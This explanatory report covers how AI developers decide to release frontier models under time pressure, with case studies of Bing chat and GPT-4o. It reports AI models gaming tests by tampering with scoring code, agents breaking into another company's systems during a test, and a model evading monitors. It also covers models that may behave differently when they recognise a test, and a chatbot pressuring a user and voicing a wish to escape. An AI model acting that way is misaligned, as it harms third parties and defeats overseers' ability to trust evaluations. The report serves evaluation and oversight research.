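# Release decisions for advanced AI systems under time pressure and limited information

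## What a release decision is and what information it needs

A release decision is an organisation's choice to go ahead with, restrict, delay or stop the training, internal use or public release of an AI model. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, make several such decisions over the life of each model, usually while tests are still running and rivals are only months away.

The term also covers decisions made before launch day, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further break-ins during tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

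### One model's path from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, went through most of the decision points in public view. A large model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. The developer decides whether to start each run and whether to let it continue. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls, and restarted a large reinforcement learning run only on 28 August. Training is the easiest choice to reverse, because a developer can save a copy of the half-trained model, stop, and resume later, losing mostly time.

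Internal deployment, the developer's use of a model in its own work, comes next. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. The Critical level is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. A model meets it if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Suspicion alone led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that fell short of tighter security rules. The company did not announce until 1 September that the model met the threshold.

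OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two further gates at this stage: tests of alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) that could block internal use, and a period of restricted use before staff in general could use Astra to write code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since announced its own gate, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its own staff, but doing so doesn't remove the code the model wrote or undo any damage it did to other people's servers.

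OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with a staged release for its most dangerous skills. Staged release means opening a model to a few users first and to more as evidence accumulates. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to people defending computer systems. General release opens the model to everyone who signs up. In both cases the model runs on the company's own servers, so the company can tighten a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo an attack that a user has already carried out.

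Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass it on. The developer therefore has to estimate how dangerous any future holder could make the model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, whose weights it published in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company deliberately retrained the model towards dangerous abilities to see whether a malicious user could push it to a "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publication, which is one reason OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra.

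The developer decides at each of these points. OpenAI did not name a person or committee in its account of Astra's path. Outside testers supply evidence and advice, and after weights are released, everyone with a copy decides what to do with it. Two companies can also look at similar risks and choose differently. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down that month, while Anthropic held that it needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

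Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model from its system card, the report the developer publishes on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, after it had made the decision.

### What the tests are and why they take time

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Their tasks take work to build and become less informative as models improve or the answers enter training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much further the ability goes, and OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously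 unknown flaws, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers.

Testers then have to get the best performance out of the model, a process called elicitation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test may give the model fewer attempts, less computing time or worse tools than later users will, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the result. One working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can produce one, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up too early. Testers can only find out which by trying other prompts and better tools.

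Even a well-built task needs many runs, because the same model may behave differently each time. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. That bound is about 3% after 100 runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of safeguards, because an attacker can keep trying. Safeguards include the model's trained habit of refusing, separate filters that screen requests, and monitors that stop suspicious activity. On its set of "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a refusal, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cybersecurity requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another of OpenAI's tests accounts for repeated attempts by counting the defence as successful only if the model resists every attempt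 in a series. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, but if attempts were independent, about 330 of them would give the attacker an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures, and testers have to imitate that learning too.

People do much of the imitation. In red-teaming, experts, and now other models too, try to provoke harmful behaviour and get past specific safeguards. OpenAI also tests a model's ability through what it calls expert probing. For GPT-5, biology specialists worked through their own scenarios with a version of the model that refuses nothing, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice. There are few such specialists, and Ziosi and colleagues note that more realistic tests tend to be slower and more expensive, especially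 when they need many qualified participants.

All this produces transcripts, which can show things a score leaves out, such as a model solving its task by breaking out of the test. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU. At five minutes each, one person would need more than six working years to read them. Software can do the first sorting, but it can miss things. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes get past the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

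When testers find a fault and engineers repair it, the earlier test results describe an older version of the model or filter. OpenAI reruns its old jailbreaks to check that they are still blocked, then has attackers look for new ones. If they find another fault, the cycle repeats. The test itself can also be faulty. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly.

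External testing, in which people or organizations outside the developer examine the model, can catch what the developer's own staff overlook. But it takes time to arrange confidentiality agreements and secure access, and for outsiders to learn an unfamiliar model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its costly experiments, and even this took several weeks. The depth of access matters as much as the time. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who saw only a model's outputs missed risks. They also warn that a developer who chooses and pays the assessor can influence the method and timetable. OpenAI pays its assessors and reviews their reports before publication, but says that no payment depends on the result.

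None of these tests measures risk directly. Risk depends on the model's ability to write an attack, but also on who will have access to the model, what they want, and how well the targets defend themselves. Somebody still has to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable.

### Two ways to be wrong

That judgement can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful release means releasing a model that fuller information would have shown to be unacceptably dangerous, and a wrongful delay means holding back one that it would have shown to be acceptable.

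The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates who can be harmed by the first error. People can disagree about whether the mistake was running the model or isolating the test badly, but the victim was a company that had no say in either. With a more capable model, the victims could be the users of a hospital network or a power grid.

Wrongful delay also harms people, though they seldom know it and nobody can count them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that argues for slowing down, Anthropic's chief executive writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. He gives this as a personal reason for urgency about AI, which he expects to speed up medicine. A more immediate example is the security teams that could have used Astra in August to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker did.

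A developer that restricts a model accepts a little of both errors. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Some harmful requests will presumably still get through.

### Four conditions that resemble one another

Several things can leave a developer with less information than it wants when it decides, and the remedies differ. For example, three testers with 60 person-days of work to do on a new model need 20 days if the work divides evenly.

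A fixed deadline sets the date of the decision regardless of what the testers know by then. If the launch is ten days away and the testers can finish only half their work in that time, delaying it by another ten days lets them finish the rest.

A company can lose a lot by delaying a release even if it has no launch date. It is free to take its 20 days, but each day loses it revenue or some of its lead, and it may decide that the last ten are not worth the loss. Late in 2026 Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Abolishing launch dates would not reduce this pressure, but it would ease if coming first brought a smaller reward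 or if rivals waited too.

If the trouble is too few staff, six testers could finish in ten days. Scripps News reported that Anthropic used its delay partly in this way, moving technical employees to safety and security work. But extra people help only with work that can be divided among them, and a retest, for example, cannot begin until the repair is finished.

Some uncertainty would remain however much time a developer had. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and more tests of the same kind will not show whether this is the reason. After the launch, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some harms appear only once customers have built a model into their own products. Another month in the laboratory would reveal little about those harms, but a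 staged release might reveal more because it produces evidence that the laboratory lacks.

Time pressure, in the strict sense, means having less time than the decision-maker would take if delay had no downsides. Deadlines and the downsides of delay both create it, and a shortage of staff makes it worse. Uncertainty that no amount of testing would resolve is a separate problem, and a developer that attributes it to time pressure will mistakenly ask for more time.

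### Why the quality of a decision is hard to measure

Finding out whether time pressure makes release decisions worse requires telling good decisions from bad ones, and outcomes are a poor guide. Suppose each model a careless developer releases has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and each model a careful developer releases has a 1% chance. After ten releases, the careless developer still has about a 60% chance of having had no disasters, compared with about 90% for the careful one, so a clean record is weak evidence of care. A developer may also test thoroughly, reason well and still release a model that does harm.

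Decisions to withhold a model are even harder to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, over safety concerns. No one can observe the harm this prevented if the model was dangerous, and its would-be users cannot prove what they lost if it was harmless. Releasing a model after a delay gives only partial evidence of whether the delay was needed, because the model comes out with safeguards that the delay made possible. Even if Astra had caused no trouble after its launch, that would not have shown that the August pause was unnecessary.

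We are left to examine how the decision was made: what the decision-makers knew on the day, what they could have learned in another week, and what disadvantages that delay would have had. Most of that record is held inside the companies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog hostile to Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining, and that nobody outside will see the day it starts.

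## How much time testers of AI models have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test the safety of new models, down from months. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023. Windows Central relays one person's account that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into that work. In April 2025 testers were examining o3, which OpenAI released on the 16th. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious, not less.

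Some of the complaints were about the depth of the tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had retrained only older, less capable models to have dangerous abilities, as a test. OpenAI later used this method on gpt-oss. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave such a result only for GPT-4o.

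METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

If GPT-4's testers had stopped after a week, whatever they found in the second month would have come out after release. But they were also working out how to test such a model, so a later team that starts with their methods may find the same things sooner.

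### The published windows

The testing window is the time between testers' first access to a model and the release decision. Developers rarely disclose when they decided, so the published figures give either the time a tester spent working or the gap between first access and launch. miclchen used an AI model to collect these figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked the result. The entries for o3 and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, agree with OpenAI's system card and METR's report, but the other entries deserve more caution.

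METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. METR (2026) also described its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but did not say how long it lasted. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* mentions only a limited window in March for testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Two of the other testers in the table are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The remaining three are Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models; SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology; and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI that has its own red team.

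| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version and access | Limits on the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outside experts | Up to six months in all | – | Individual testers' time unknown | Windows Central |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Google's outside testers | "A number of weeks" | February checkpoint, outputs only | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch | Successive snapshots | Individual testers' time unknown | miclchen |
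| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for o1-mini) | Before release | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | – | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | – | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Simple scaffolds only | OpenAI; Briefly |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft | Several weeks | Several checkpoints | Tester not independent | miclchen |
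| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Under a week | Early snapshot (AISI) | Short notice | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, some with visible reasoning | No exact comparison of scaffolds; few reasoning records read | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 8 days; one week | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; US CAISI | 3 working days; one week | – | – | miclchen |
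| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 | METR | "Limited", length unpublished | Early version | Too few long tasks | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Length unpublished | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning | Cheating spoiled the measurement | METR |
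| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Remote access through an API | Preliminary; no alignment assessment | METR |

The well-known contrast between six months of testing for GPT-4 and a few days for o3 compares the length of a whole testing programme with the time particular testers had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but it did not publish how long any of them had the model. METR had more than a few days with o3. OpenAI put METR's work at 15 days and METR put it at three weeks, figures that would match if OpenAI was counting working days.

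Testing time has varied since GPT-4 rather than falling steadily. METR's testing windows lasted about a week until February 2025, and two to three weeks in the later cases where it gave a length. The UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, less than three months later. In every case where a single organisation's testing time is recorded in days, it was shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice calls appropriate for most such tests.

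Apollo's testing of Opus 4.6 is the clearest case in which a lack of time left a question open. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo concluded that it needed further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment and Anthropic had to decide on the release without one.

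Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. The company disclosed in its system card for Opus 4.6 that staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software for testing it. A model could exploit this to mislead its testers. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, the company set aside 24 hours to review an early version's alignment before opening it to staff in general. Later in the year, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait, but it applies only to research on future models.

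### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient. It also said that the checkpoints it gave testers, which are versions of a model saved during development, were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation saves time, as METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrates. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Models sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. METR used another AI model as a monitor to search 385 runs for cheating, and it flagged 27. People read those 27 and judged that 14 involved cheating. The same monitor had caught 95% of the cases of cheating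 that METR had already identified in other models.

With the software, METR's staff did not have to read 358 transcripts, but the final estimate still depended on their judgement. Counting the 14 runs as failures lowered the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The staff also read failed runs themselves and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to about three and a half hours.

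Decisions of this kind mattered far more when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these numbers as robust. Someone had to decide what counted as cheating and write tasks that left less room for it, and faster computers would not have helped with that. OpenAI's reply is therefore persuasive about running tests and sorting their results, but much less so about designing and interpreting tests.

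The claim about near-identical checkpoints is harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI gave o3's outside testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates, though it described METR's work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing scores for the tested and released versions on the same tests, including tests of safeguards, because two equally capable versions can refuse different requests.

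Even the final version of a model can reach testers with a fault. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second was final. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR describes the test as lasting two weeks, but it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after the warning.

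### What short and long windows can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what testers can do with different amounts of time. In one to three weeks, they can use public benchmarks, shared collections of prompts and basic red-teaming. These reveal obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of whether a model is near a capability threshold. Testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds for the particular model or repeat failed runs in that time.

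With 20 business days or more, testers can do those things and are more likely to find hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues add that longer access also reduces false alarms, because testers can repeat a surprising result before they report it. More time can therefore prevent a wrongful delay as well as a wrongful release. But longer access can also push back the launch. If the launch date is fixed, a developer that wants a month of outside testing must hand over the model a month early, and may change it a good deal before release.

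These judgements are plausible, but the paper bases them on earlier literature and discussions with experts. Nobody has tested them by randomly assigning some testers a week and others a month with the same model. Ready-made methods can also uncover problems that are not "obvious". METR had 15 days with o3 and found that it cheated in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, to make a piece of code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timer.

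How much time testers need depends partly on what the developer lets them see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them retrain the model on their own data and see some of its internal values, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Testers can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is without generating thousands of answers. White-box access opens the whole system, including its internal calculations. A week of grey-box access may therefore be more useful than a longer period of black-box access, although it carries a greater risk that the developer's secrets leak.

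How much testing a model needs also depends on how close it is to a danger line. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete half the time, ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. On pessimistic assumptions, METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach about 13 and a half hours within six months. It judged that even 20 hours would be too little for the catastrophes it was considering, in which AI speeds up AI research more than tenfold or survives on its own while evading shutdown. A rough measurement was enough to support that conclusion, provided progress stayed on trend.

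In March 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for the early Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so another two weeks of testing with the same tasks would have added little. METR needed longer tasks. It can write those before a developer hands over a model, but this takes work because METR mostly learns how long a task takes by having contractors complete it. Eight months after that estimate, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

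### Limits other than the deadline

Some tests are short for reasons other than a developer's deadline. In June 2025 METR published results for models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement, so neither company set it a deadline. METR spent only about one workday trying to get the best performance out of each model, less than it had spent on some earlier ones. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so more days mean more hours of expert work. That assumption fails if the same few people must move on to the next model. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite having raised the money.

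Testers also need information that only the developer has to answer some questions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed the model's abilities and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR did not check these statements independently. When the time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also warned that future models might merely learn to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitors. It thought a traditional test before release could never rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

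Anthropic has since moved towards such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave the researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic waived its right to block their publications, except for a few categories of information such as customer data and details of model design. People already working inside a company don't have to spend the first days of each test arranging access. They can also see a model well before its release, when a bad result would be easier to act on.

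In a separate review of Anthropic that began earlier in 2026, METR interviewed researchers and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. It concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's ten days with Opus 5.5 had produced only preliminary evidence on a related question, whether AI was dramatically speeding up the company's research. But the deeper review was harder for anyone else to check. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", partly to keep competitors from copying what was speeding it up.

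### When the public sees the results

Outsiders sometimes learn what safety tests a company ran only after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, the day the model was released, and OpenAI was equally prompt with GPT-6 Astra. But both companies had usually published on release day before, so these cases are little evidence of whether Google and xAI have changed.

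Even a card published on time can give a stronger impression than the tests justify. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing was consistent with its own findings on the model's ability to do AI research. In a summary included in the same card, METR cautioned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic also had a chance to edit that summary, although METR approved the final text.

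### Gaps in the record

The published testing windows may not be representative, because miclchen could include only models for which somebody had disclosed a length. A company that gave testers two days has less reason to disclose it than one that gave them a month. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's model evaluation reports, with none between November 2025 and June 2026, although METR tested Mythos Preview in that period. The list also has no report on GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether METR tested that model.

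Contracts also affect which findings become public. Under OpenAI's standard terms, testers' findings about an unreleased model are confidential, and testers need the company's written approval to publish them. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on secret information, and says the public should not treat such tests as formal oversight.

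Testing times are also hard to compare across years. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had 170 tasks and automated monitors that GPT-4's first testers did not have. Testers may have learned more in two weeks in 2025 than in two weeks in 2022, but the newer model could also do more, so they had more to examine.

A short testing window does not prove that a release decision was bad. A week may be enough for a small update to a model that is far from any dangerous capability threshold, while a month may be too short for a model that recognises tests. Testers could measure the value of extra time by recording their conclusions after one week, testing for three more, and publishing both sets of conclusions. This would show whether their findings changed, but not whether the developer would have changed its decision.

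## Three AI releases made under pressure

Judging whether more testing would have changed a decision requires looking at particular decisions, few of which have left much of a public record. Three exceptions are Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot in February 2023, OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. In each case, the company went ahead even though somebody had misgivings beforehand.

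### Bing chat, February 2023

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced a chatbot of its own, and hoped it would win search users from Google. A limited group got access first. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft confirmed this only in March, after five weeks of public use (Fortune, 2023). The testing periods of later models seem rushed compared with GPT-4's, but part of the public was already using GPT-4 through Bing before its official release.

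Microsoft had reason to expect trouble. It had tested a chatbot in India in late 2022, and by late November some users had reported similar problems on the company's own question-and-answer forum, according to Futurism. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* gives the trial chatbot's name as "Sidney".

OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's team warned of the risks of launching too early, and that Microsoft knew it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. ChatGPT competed with the new Bing, so OpenAI was not a neutral adviser, but its warning proved accurate.

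On 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It declared its love for him and tried to convince him to leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). It also claimed that its real name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape from the search engine, according to a later Fortune article (2023). During the first week, Microsoft found that answers went wrong in long chats. It then limited users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*.

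Microsoft needed only days to introduce that limit on conversation length. It could have launched with the limit in place if it had tested enough long conversations beforehand, or had followed up the complaints from India, which it had more than two months to do. Fixing the underlying fault might have taken much longer.

Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's consumer marketing, defended early release that month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as saying in an interview, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He had a point, because the public will have conversations that no employee would think of trying. But Microsoft had already received that kind of feedback from users outside the lab, in its trial in India. Semafor observed that Microsoft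 did not at first disclose the trial or what it had learned from it, so outsiders couldn't ask what the company had done with the feedback.

Accounts also differ on whether Microsoft skipped a safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, meant to examine new models for major risks before release. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different account in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald also ran. He said people had told him that Microsoft tested the new Bing in India without the board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4. By his account, the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely, then did nothing to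 stop the wider rollout. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied at the time that the trial had used no OpenAI model. He said a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, supported the accusation in court in May 2026, testifying that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Even so, Campbell's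 sworn testimony deserves more weight than Kokotajlo's second-hand account. Microsoft's records of which model it ran in India would settle whether the accusation is true.

Both accusations of a missing approval concern the trial in India. In these accounts, neither Kokotajlo nor Campbell claims that the February launch went ahead without a review. But which model the trial used affects how much Microsoft knew in February. If the trial ran on GPT-4, the company had more than two months of complaints about the model it was about to launch. If Shaw's reply was correct, the complaints were about a different system and were a weaker warning.

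### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, meeting the May launch date its leaders had set. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as an incident that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed these tests into a single week. Three people, speaking anonymously because they feared retaliation, told the paper about the pressure to hurry. One complained that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

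The employees who objected expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, but they were dismayed that OpenAI was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the dangers of much more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had left in February, before the final tests of GPT-4o.

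OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful for staff but that the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the preparedness team, who also wouldn't be named, told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April. In the weeks before the launch, his team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the team couldn't interpret results in advance, and it had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to do so.

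The team member and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, also agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback makes the party invitation look less damning, since OpenAI expected to launch some version whatever the tests showed. It also took some pressure off the testers, because a bad result would not stop the launch. But it meant the tests could decide only which version came out. If both versions had shared a danger that the earlier tests had missed, launching the older one would not have helped.

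The preparedness team's week was only part of the testing. Eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o's risks. OpenAI's later *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* puts the number at more than 100 and adds that they had access to successive snapshots for several months. This and the Post's report can both be true if the outside experts spent months on earlier versions and the preparedness team had a week with the version meant for launch. In that case, only the team's tests that week could have caught a danger added late in training.

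Another few weeks might not have changed the decision, because the Post's sources did not name a dangerous ability that the tests had missed. But the extra time would have let the advisers examine the scores properly. OpenAI seems to have agreed that the schedule was too tight, since it promised after the launch to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". Less than a year later, testers of o3 complained that they had only days to test it.

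OpenAI kept to the May date for releasing GPT-4o but delayed some of its functions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, it held back some multimedia features and put off the voice function until the autumn for further safety tests.

Readers of the Post could not check how close its three anonymous sources were to the tests, or whether they had a grudge. Insiders had reason to be careful. Until that spring, departing staff could lose their shares under OpenAI's standard exit papers if they criticised the company, and Kokotajlo put his stake at about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. The anonymity matters less than usual here, because an OpenAI representative confirmed that the tests took a week and that the schedule was tight. The sources and the company disagree about whether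 a week was enough.

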